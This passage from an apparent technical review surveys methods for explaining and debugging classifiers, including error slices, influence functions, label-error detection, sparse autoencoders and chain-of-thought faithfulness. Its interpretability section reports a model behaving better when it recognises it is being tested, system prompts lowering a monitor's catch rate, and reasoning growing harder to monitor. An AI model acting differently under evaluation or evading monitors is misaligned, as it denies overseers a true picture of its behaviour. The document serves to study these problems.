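Defenders of these methods can reply that many failures come from a badly chosen comparison. In the credit card example, comparing the flagged student with an average customer gave +7.46 for balance and −0.45 for student status. Comparing the same student with another who owes $1,900, whom the bank would not flag, gives +1.15 for balance and 0 for student status. This second baseline answers the student's question, which was why the bank flagged them and not a similar student. But someone still has to choose the baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that their two baselines for integrated gradients performed differently and that there was no way to know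 in advance which would suit a task.

Explanations can also be judged by whether they help with a particular task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision problem in which a developer uses explanations to change a classifier and is scored on the repaired classifier's accuracy on new cases. A convincing explanation that didn't lead to better repairs would have no value by this measure.

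A narrow enough question may be answerable without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing whether a small change in a feature affects the score by making the change many times and looking at the results. Suppose the score can't change faster than the feature, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and we want to detect a score change of 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random tests would find the effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. With ten features changing together, the method takes about 20,000 tests, which a computer can run easily. The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works only for checking a specific suspicion.

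Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactuals mainly as a way to help the person affected by a decision. They list three aims: understanding the decision, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change to get a better result. Counterfactuals serve the last aim best, but the advice can fail. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 will have spent less time with their employer, which the model may count against them. The advice also applies only to the current model, and retraining could move the cut-off before the applicant reapplies.

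Contesting a decision is harder. If the income on file is wrong, a counterfactual about income shows the applicant that the mistake matters. But it doesn't reveal biased training labels, because it is true of the model whether or not the labels are biased.

### What European law requires

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to an explanation of a particular automated decision. They added that even a binding right would cover only certain decisions made without human involvement.

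The Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that were actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

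Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't fully automated, so it could cover cases in which a model makes a recommendation and an official decides. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

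Neither the judgment nor Article 86 prescribes a method such as SHAP or LIME. If a company told the customer in the and/or example that her late payment and high balance counted equally, she still wouldn't know whether paying on time would have changed the result. She would know if the company followed the court's suggestion about different data and tested removing each feature alone and both together.

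## Can errors be found by grouping cases or tracing training data?

An engineer can look for a fault without explaining any single decision, for example by searching for a slice, a describable group of cases on which the classifier does unusually badly. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right, but only 60% of one group of 500. Someone who sees only the overall figure has no reason to suspect a problem, yet that group accounts for 200 of the classifier's 500 errors, and accuracy on the other 9,500 cases is 96.8%.

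*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group S for which

average loss in S > average loss over all cases + ε,

where the engineer chooses the margin ε. The members should also have enough in common for a person to describe them. The search uses cases that were not in the training data, because a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly and makes few errors there.

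### Searching combinations of features

When cases have named features, a program can simply try combinations of them. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called SliceFinder that starts with groups defined by one condition, such as "education = doctorate". It compares each group S with everyone else, S′, and calculates the effect size

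√2 × (average loss in S − average loss in S′) / √(σ_S² + σ_S′²),

where σ_S and σ_S′ are the standard deviations of the individual losses. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the group of 500 above has an effect size of about 1.0. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is large.

SliceFinder takes the groups whose effect size is above a chosen minimum and tests them for statistical significance, largest group first. It reports the groups that pass and adds a second condition to the others, then a third, until it has found as many groups as the user asked for.

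Chung and colleagues tried this with SliceFinder on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The largest slice it reported was 14,065 married people, nearly half the data, with an effect size of 0.58. Married people's incomes may be harder to predict from the available features, in which case many of the errors are unavoidable rather than a fault in the model. Because SliceFinder doesn't subdivide a group it has already reported, the result also doesn't show whether the errors come mainly from a smaller group of married people.

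One clue to the cause of an error is whether other classifiers fail on the same cases. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) have a language model tag images with attributes such as colour and background, then search combinations of tags for the groups of images, or slices, where a classifier does worst. Four networks that locate objects in street scenes shared on average 86% of their worst slices, but three networks that classify bears shared only 31%. They attribute the shared failures to the difficulty of the task and the others to the data. But networks trained on similar data could also share a fault, so shared failures are only a hint that the task is difficult.

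### Slices that appear by chance

With 20 yes/no features, there are 9,920 groups defined by up to three conditions. If a classifier's errors fell at random, testing each group at the usual 5% level would flag about 500 of them. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 9,920 tests, each group would have to pass at the 0.0005% level, and many real slices would fail. SliceFinder instead uses a method called α-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms. Each test spends some of the budget, and each significant result adds to it. This keeps

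(expected number of false discoveries) / (expected number of discoveries) ≤ α,

where α might be 5%. Testing the largest groups first helps, because real effects are easiest to confirm there.

Some searches lack this safeguard. Chen and colleagues count any group of at least ten images as an error slice if its accuracy is more than 20 percentage points below the overall figure, and they report 1,086 slices for one bear classifier. If a network is 78% accurate, ten images picked at random would qualify about one time in 20, so some of the 1,086 are probably due to chance. Checking a slice on fresh images would show whether it is real. It would also give a fairer estimate of the error rate, because a search for the worst groups tends to pick those whose error rates were high by chance.

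### Grouping images that have no named features

Photographs don't come with features such as "education". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group them by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that similar images get similar lists. That network learned from images with captions, so it can compute embeddings for phrases too. Domino then looks for clusters that give the highest total, over all images, of

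log Σ_j P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

Here P(j) is the share of images in cluster j, and the other terms measure how typical the image's embedding z, label y and assigned class ŷ are of that cluster. Raising γ puts more emphasis on grouping images with the same kind of mistake and less on grouping images that look alike. To describe a cluster, Domino picks the phrase whose embedding best matches how the cluster differs from the rest of its class.

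Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 problems, each with a known slice where the classifier did badly. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The method sorted 22,281 test images into 15 clusters, and the network's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them. Across groups defined by recorded information, such as age, race and the direction of the X-ray, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%, so a hospital that checked only those groups would have missed the largest gaps.

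The meaning of the clusters is less clear. In the worst one, the network labeled almost every heart enlarged, so its accuracy was about 61%, the share of hearts that were actually enlarged. This cluster differed from the others mainly in the network's high scores, which describe the error but don't explain it. Two other clusters contained many images with support devices such as tubes, but the network detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. None of the more than 80 recorded attributes explained the difference.

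### Does the description fit the errors?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. The researchers showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs and asked them to describe a group on which an object-recognition network did badly. They then collected a larger sample of photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on that sample was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

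By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random sets of misclassified photographs. Only Domino was significantly better than the random sets. The three students who saw each slice all agreed on its description only a quarter of the time.

A description that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs was no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall (60% compared with 61%). Suppose a network recognises 90% of trains, both in snow and elsewhere, and the data include 1,000 trains in snow. It misses 100 of them, and a program looking for similar errors could easily return 20 of those. Every photograph would show snow, even though snow doesn't make the network more likely to miss a train. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore uses discovered slices to generate hypotheses, and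 tests each hypothesis by looking for all the examples that match it, including those the model gets right.

The words that describe a slice may also be misleading because they usually come from a separate network rather than the classifier. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *CB-SLICE* by studying networks that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those concepts. An engineer can change one concept and see whether the class changes.

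They tried this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. The network classified about 80% of land birds in front of water correctly, although researchers usually blame errors in this set on the background. In one slice of misclassified land birds, the network had also wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Describing that slice as "land birds in front of water" would therefore leave out part of the cause. The method needs good concept labels and works only for networks of this type, so it can't show why an ordinary network failed.

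### Does finding a slice lead to a repair?

Eyuboglu and colleagues list three common reasons a classifier does badly on a slice, or group of cases. The cases may be rare in the training data, the classifier may rely on something that usually accompanies the class but is missing here, or the labels in this group may be unusually unreliable. The remedies are, respectively, more examples, data that break the association, and better labels, but a high error rate doesn't show which one is needed.

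Collapsed lungs are a well-known example. *LADDER* (2024) reports that a network detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest tube but only 31% in patients without one. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition, so the network may have learned to detect tubes rather than collapsed lungs. The gap could also exist because patients without a tube have smaller collapses, which are harder to see.

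Changing the training data can help separate them. *LADDER* retrained the network's last layer on a set of images balanced for attributes such as the tube. Accuracy on patients without tubes rose from 60.3% to 76.2% (the paper doesn't reconcile this starting figure with the 31%). On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 69.1% to 91.4%. These gains suggest that the networks had relied too much on the tube and the background, though the retraining also used extra images, which could have helped on their own.

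Chen and colleagues checked for that by comparing images chosen from the worst slices with the same number of extra images chosen at random. They measured the results on test images they had not used to find the slices.

| Task and measure | Before | With random images | With images from worst slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears (accuracy) | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Locating people's joints (average precision) | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
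| Detecting objects (mean average precision) | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

Choosing from the slices helped in all three tasks, but for bears, random images alone produced 3.7 of the 5.9 percentage points of improvement. Without that comparison, the 5.9-point figure would have overstated the benefit of using the slices.

Repairing one slice can also damage others. Chen and colleagues trained the bear classifier further on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on the slice they wanted to fix and from 84.0% to 86.2% on overlapping slices, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated ones. They measured accuracy on the same images in which they had found the slice, so these figures don't show that the repair would hold on new images.

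Many repair methods train the classifier to do better on its worst group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that this requires knowing the groups or approximating them. Bissoto and colleagues report, as a proof of concept, that discovered clusters can be used as the groups. If such a repair succeeds, the grouping was useful, even if nobody can say what the members of each group have in common.

### Tracing an error to training examples

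Another approach looks for the training examples responsible for an error. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the classifier and see what changes, but with 50,000 examples this would take 50,000 retrainings. Influence functions, an older statistical tool that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern classifiers in 2017, estimate the result from the trained model:

change in loss on case t if we remove example z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

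The last term, ∇L(z), lists how steeply the example's loss changes with each weight. H is a table of how quickly the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights change. Where those slopes change faster, the example moves the weights less. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H, H⁻¹, and dividing by the number of examples, n, gives the change in the weights. Multiplying that by ∇L(t) gives the change in the loss on case t.

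A very simple model outputs the same number w for every case. Suppose the loss is the squared error, nine training examples have the value 2, and a tenth has the value 12 because of a typing mistake. The best w is the average, 3. There, the slope of the loss on the mistaken example is 2 × (3 − 12) = −18, and H is 2, so the formula predicts that removing the example will change w by −18 / (2 × 10) = −0.9. Retraining without it changes w by −1. For a new case whose true value is 0, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 5.4, and it falls by 5.

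The formula assumes that training has reached a lowest point of the loss and that removing one example moves the weights only slightly. Training a deep network often doesn't reach such a point, and it is so sensitive to the data that removing one example can move the weights a lot. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small image network. Samyadeep Basu and others later found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Juhan Bae and others argued in 2022 that, for deep networks, the formula approximates the effect of continuing training from the current weights without the example, rather than the effect of starting training again without it.

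Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and others introduced in 2022, rely on actual retraining. The researchers trained hundreds of thousands of networks, each on a random part of a training set. For each test image, they fitted a weighted sum that predicts the image's score based on which training images were included. This resembles LIME, with training images in place of words. TRAK, from 2023, is designed to reach similar accuracy with only a handful of trained networks. It treats each network as linear near its final weights, compresses the lists of slopes, and applies a version of the influence formula.

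Researchers test such methods by using them to predict how a classifier would score a case after training on random subsets of the data, then retraining on those subsets to compare. In 2025, Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote that existing methods' estimates for large networks often correlate only weakly with the true results. Their method, MAGIC, comes much closer by calculating how each example affects every step of training. It does this for one training run with its random choices fixed, so its estimates may not apply to another run on the same data.

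Even a perfect estimate of an example's influence would not show whether the example is wrong. A correctly labelled picture of an unusual cat may make the classifier worse at recognising a particular dog. Scores for single examples can also miss a shared cause, just as removing one feature at a time can. If ten nearly identical mislabelled pictures cause an error, each may appear harmless. Chung and colleagues suggested extending influence functions to whole slices, which would help. No attribution method can identify an example that isn't in the data, such as the young people missing from Rotterdam's training set.

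### Finding wrong labels

Confident learning, a method that Curtis Northcutt and others published in 2021, looks for examples whose labels are wrong. The program first obtains scores for every example from a classifier that did not see that example in training. For each class j, it then calculates a threshold:

t_j = average score for class j among examples labelled j.

The program flags a label as a probable mistake if the example's score for some other class j is at least t_j, the average score for class j among examples labelled j. Suppose pictures labelled "cat" have an average cat score of 0.9 and pictures labelled "dog" have an average dog score of 0.7. The program flags a picture labelled "cat" with a dog score of 0.75, but not a picture labelled "dog" with a cat score of 0.75. Separate thresholds stop it from flagging too many labels just because the classifier tends to give higher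 scores for cats.

Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used this method on ten widely used test sets and asked people to check the flagged labels. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. If 6% of labels are wrong, a classifier that gets every image right will appear to be only 94% accurate. But people confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as mistakes, so automatically changing or deleting all of them would remove many correct labels.

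The damage could be worst where the classifier already does badly. A network that relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs will give a low score to a collapsed lung without one, and the program may flag the correct label as an error. Deleting such examples would make them even rarer in the training data. The method can also miss a consistent error, because it searches for labels that disagree with the pattern in the others. In the American health model, the label recorded cost instead of need for every patient, so comparing the labels with each other would have given little basis for flagging any of them.

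### Sorting the errors themselves

People can also read the misclassified cases and sort them by likely cause. *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers* (de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) did this for product and film reviews that none of its classifiers could correctly label as positive or negative. The study used 60 such reviews from each of three datasets. Four people read each review, decided whether the classifiers or the recorded label was wrong, and chose a reason from a list.

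| Dataset | Classifiers wrong | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 50% | 33% |
| PangMovie | 65% | 16.7% |
| VaderMovie | almost 80% | 6.7% |

In the rest, the readers were unsure or disagreed. One Amazon review labelled positive said that a rope "completely broke off after a couple of months". These labels came from customers' star ratings, so a customer who chose the wrong number of stars would produce a wrong label.

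The 33% is the share of apparent errors that come from wrong labels, not the share of all Amazon labels that are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reviews have wrong labels, and the classifiers classify all 20 correctly but misclassify 40 others. Wrong labels would then account for a third of the apparent errors but affect only 2% of the reviews. As the classifiers improve, wrong labels will account for a larger share of the apparent errors.

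Among the other reasons, readers most often chose mixed opinions for the product reviews, while sarcasm was a major reason for the film reviews. They also found many reviews with clear clues that the classifiers had missed. A closer look at 52 of these suggested that the classifiers had trouble with comparisons and contrasts in product reviews, and with clues that required knowledge of films and directors in VaderMovie.

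These categories are less certain than they may appear. de Andrade and colleagues counted two votes out of four as a consensus if the other two readers disagreed with each other. All the classifiers also used the same network's representation of the text, so "no classifier could get it right" may partly reflect a weakness of that network.

A program can sometimes predict errors without such categories. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) predicts whether a language model will misread a figure of speech, using measures such as how unlikely the model rates each word. This can warn a user about a particular sentence, but an unlikely word may not be the cause of the mistake.

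A sarcastic review may also be misclassified for reasons other than its sarcasm. De Andrade and colleagues suggest flagging possibly sarcastic texts for the classifier. A more direct test of the cause would be to rewrite the review in plain words, changing as little else as possible, and see whether the classifiers then label it correctly.

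## Do a network's inner workings or its own stated reasons explain its decisions?

Rewriting a sarcastic review tests only a reason that someone already suspects for a classifier's error. Researchers can also look inside a neural network for cues that nobody suspected. They call the attempt to explain networks from the inside mechanistic interpretability. For any case, each layer of the network outputs a list of numbers, called activations, which anyone with the weights can record. A language model calculates such a list at every layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

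### Containing information and using it

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. For example, a researcher could run 1,000 biographies through a network, record the activations, and train a logistic regression to predict each person's gender from them. If the probe predicts gender accurately on new biographies, the activations contain information about gender.

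A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose a credit network has a unit that outputs 1 for students and 0 for everyone else, but the next layer gives this unit a weight of 0. A probe could read student status from the unit perfectly, yet the unit would never affect a decision. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change the activations that encode it, keep the input the same, and see whether the output changes.

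Researchers can test whether a property affects a network's behaviour by using a concept direction. They average the activations for cases that have the property and subtract the average for cases that lack it. Adding a multiple of the resulting direction to the activations should make the network behave as if the property were more strongly present. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used such a direction on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. This is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but a large enough change in any direction can disturb a network, so a careful test also includes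 random directions of the same length.

Both methods need someone to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations h as

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

where b and the directions v₁, v₂ and so on stay the same for every case, and f₁, f₂ and so on measure how active each direction is in this one. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction while keeping most of the f's at zero, so only a few of many thousands of directions are active at once. Researchers call these directions features. They are patterns in the network's own activity, not measured properties of a case such as a customer's balance, so "internal features" is a clearer name. People or language models label an internal feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The label describes when the feature is active, not what it does, so showing that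 the network uses it again takes an intervention, such as setting it to zero.

A circuit is a set of internal features, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure each feature's contribution by its indirect effect,

m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x),

where x is a text, m is a number calculated from the network's output, a is the feature's activity for x, and a′ is its activity for a second text. Suppose the texts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m measures how much more probable "are" is than "is" as the next word. A feature with a large effect then helps the network match the verb to its subject. There are too many features to test one by one, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects with a version of integrated gradients.

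They then test the whole circuit by fixing everything outside it at its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing)),

which is 1 if the circuit alone performs as well as the full network. In a small language model called Pythia-70M, circuits of fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the performance at matching verbs to subjects. Circuits made of single neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison flatters the smaller circuits, because some of their parts are error terms, which contain everything an autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The circuit that the researchers interpreted by hand had 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

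### A biography classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues also used internal features to repair a text classifier meant to tell from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. They had trained the classifier, a linear model on Pythia-70M's activations, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the training data indicated whether the classifier should learn gender or profession.

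They found a circuit of 67 internal features behind the classifier's accuracy on these biographies. For each feature, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. The table shows the results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

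| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 internal features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first row implies that the original classifier got about 99% of male professors and female nurses right but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses, so it had mostly learned gender. Removing the features changed these figures to about 92% and 84%. This shows that the classifier was using gender, whereas a probe could have shown only that its activations contained information about gender. Retraining on the same one-sided biographies then raised the figures to about 95% and 91% without restoring the reliance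 on gender.

The repair worked much less well on single neurons. The researchers could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender cue, accuracy in the worst group reached only 41.5%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with another way of choosing internal features and got comparable results.

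The test was easy in one respect, because people readily recognise gender and agree that it shouldn't decide someone's profession. A person reading a classifier's internal features might not know which to remove if the classifier relied on patterns people don't perceive, like those behind adversarial examples.

### Different features from the same activations

Removing an internal feature makes most sense if the feature is a real part of the network's computation. But the same activations can be split into features in many ways. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one line. For example, an autoencoder that may use two features at a time can reconstruct the activations (1.2, 0) exactly by adding the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activity of 1. It can get the same result from (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6),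 each with an activity of 0.75, or from infinitely many other pairs.

All these reconstructions are perfect, but intervening on them can give misleading results. Removing the first feature of the first pair changes the activations to (0.6, −0.8). The second number was always 0 in the original network, so the network may now be reacting to activations that never normally occur.

In practice, autoencoders trained on the same model learn partly different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights between runs. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on an older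 model, GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, meaning that those runs had a feature pointing in roughly the same direction (a cosine of at least 0.7).

The features that almost never reappeared were active less than half as often as the stable ones. They were often active on punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, though, they covered much the same space in every run. The autoencoders seem to have divided one region in different ways, much as people can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. An explanation based on stable features should therefore still hold in a new run, while one based on unstable features may not.

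Rare features are a bigger concern for anyone looking for errors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth type recovered 43%. If real networks are similar, autoencoders are especially likely to miss a feature behind an unusual mistake.

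Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on a test of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of editing the model, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. However, one of the partly random versions could still learn somewhat, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

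Whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct also stays unexplained. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders this was 1–15% of the variation, and leaving out some of the error terms severely disrupted the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that researchers call several different measures of this remainder "dark matter", and that their figures can't be compared.

### Do sparse autoencoders improve on plain probes?

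In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on the internal features that sparse autoencoders extract with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from the same set with autoencoder probes added. They picked an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average result. The autoencoder probes also didn't help on average when training data were scarce or one class was rare, or in a direct comparison when some labels were wrong.

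One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single internal feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but did not indicate that the feature worked poorly in French.

Researchers found faults in datasets by examining internal features. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, one autoencoder feature that separated the two fairly well was active mainly on punctuation, and the researchers then noticed that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where its scores were highest, so the autoencoder was convenient but not necessary for finding the fault.

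### Locating the step where reasoning fails

Some language models, called reasoning models, write out many steps before they answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can find the step that made an answer wrong. The tests used two versions of the model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on hard mathematics problems.

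The researchers first had to decide which step was to blame for a wrong answer. They restarted the model many times from different points in its reasoning and counted how often it still reached the right answer. If the chance of success was above 10% before some step and stayed at or below 10% from there on, they blamed that step. A sign error might have this effect. Other wrong answers had no such step, either because the model almost never solved the problem or because it could still have recovered near the end.

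A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81, only slightly better than the 0.77 or 0.78 of a classifier that used eleven properties of the written text. In the larger model, the probe rated as probably correct 81% of the wrong answers that had been ruined by a single step, and 47% of the wrong answers that were still recoverable at every point tested. Another probe, which read the same activations but was trained differently, ranked these two groups in the opposite order. An engineer who used only one of the probes could easily mistake an effect of its training for a fact about the model.

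Finding the step was harder still. In all ten runs on the smaller model, a probe trained to find it did no better than a rule that ignored the activations and picked a step a fixed fraction of the way through the reasoning. An average of several probes beat the rule in one of two versions, and the researchers suspect that labels based on only 4 to 16 restarts per point were too noisy to show what the probes had learned. A search based on restarts came within two steps of the correct one in 80% of cases, but this figure overstates its accuracy because the same restarts had been used to define the correct step.

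### Can a language model explain its own decision?

People now use language models to classify text by giving them instructions, without training them on labelled examples of the task. When asked whether an email is spam and why, a model returns a class and a reason. The reason is much easier to read than the network's activations, but the same network also generates the reason, which may not describe how it arrived at the class.

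Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by planting a cue. They might ask it whether each of 1,000 emails is spam, with and without the line "my boss is sure this is spam", and check the reasons it gives when the line changes its answer. A reason is faithful in this respect if it mentions the line. If 200 answers change and 50 of the reasons mention the line, the rate is 25%. But a model's answers can also vary between runs. If 40 answers would have changed without the line, the line caused only about 160 changes, and the rate is closer to 31%.

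The results depend heavily on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, but the only cues tested were hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. It also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the cue's position and wording also matter. It mentions an earlier study in which certain system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, reduced the share of cases that a monitor caught from 16% to 5%, even though the cue still influenced the model's behaviour.

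A different test checks whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning.

If a stated reason fails the planted-cue test, it left out something that affected the decision. Passing is weaker evidence that the reason is complete, because researchers can plant only the cues they think of, and an ordinary email may contain others. An unfaithful reason can still help an email's recipient, who can check it against the message. It is less useful to an engineer investigating why the model flags legitimate emails, because it may point to the wrong cause.

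Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it more urgent to read activations directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. The tool more reliably finds the intermediate results that the model uses in its reasoning.

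### How complete can an explanation be?

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey says the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that helps with safety now or within about 18 months. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar change in December 2025. They don't rule out understanding a network nearly completely, but they consider this far out of reach and argue that partial understanding has already been useful.

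Their main advice is to judge a method by its results on a concrete task. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mostly by reconstruction error, without knowing what a lower error would let anyone do. They tested the prediction that probes built on internal features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and it was mostly false. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that ordinary probes are "really boring" but work.

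Others still think full understanding is the right goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that networks seemed more tangled than they were, largely because of poor tools and flaws in early designs. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the new view as a working hypothesis and says the exact percentages depend on what counts as one job.

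Even if that estimate is right, knowing what every neuron does would not by itself explain a decision. Each question in Rotterdam's 500 decision trees was clear, but a person's score depended on how hundreds of answers combined. Circuits are meant to describe such combinations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, finds the strongest evidence for them in narrow tasks, such as continuing a repeated pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that researchers often can't tell whether a mechanism they have found is sufficient or just one of several, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

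The two camps may also mean different things by a full account. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so nobody can say exactly when one would be complete. Repairing a classifier may not require a complete description. Marks and colleagues removed the gender cue while leaving most of Pythia-70M unexplained. But they needed the balanced biographies to measure whether the repair had worked, and reading the internal features could not have replaced that test.

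## Would a classifier built to be readable solve the problem?

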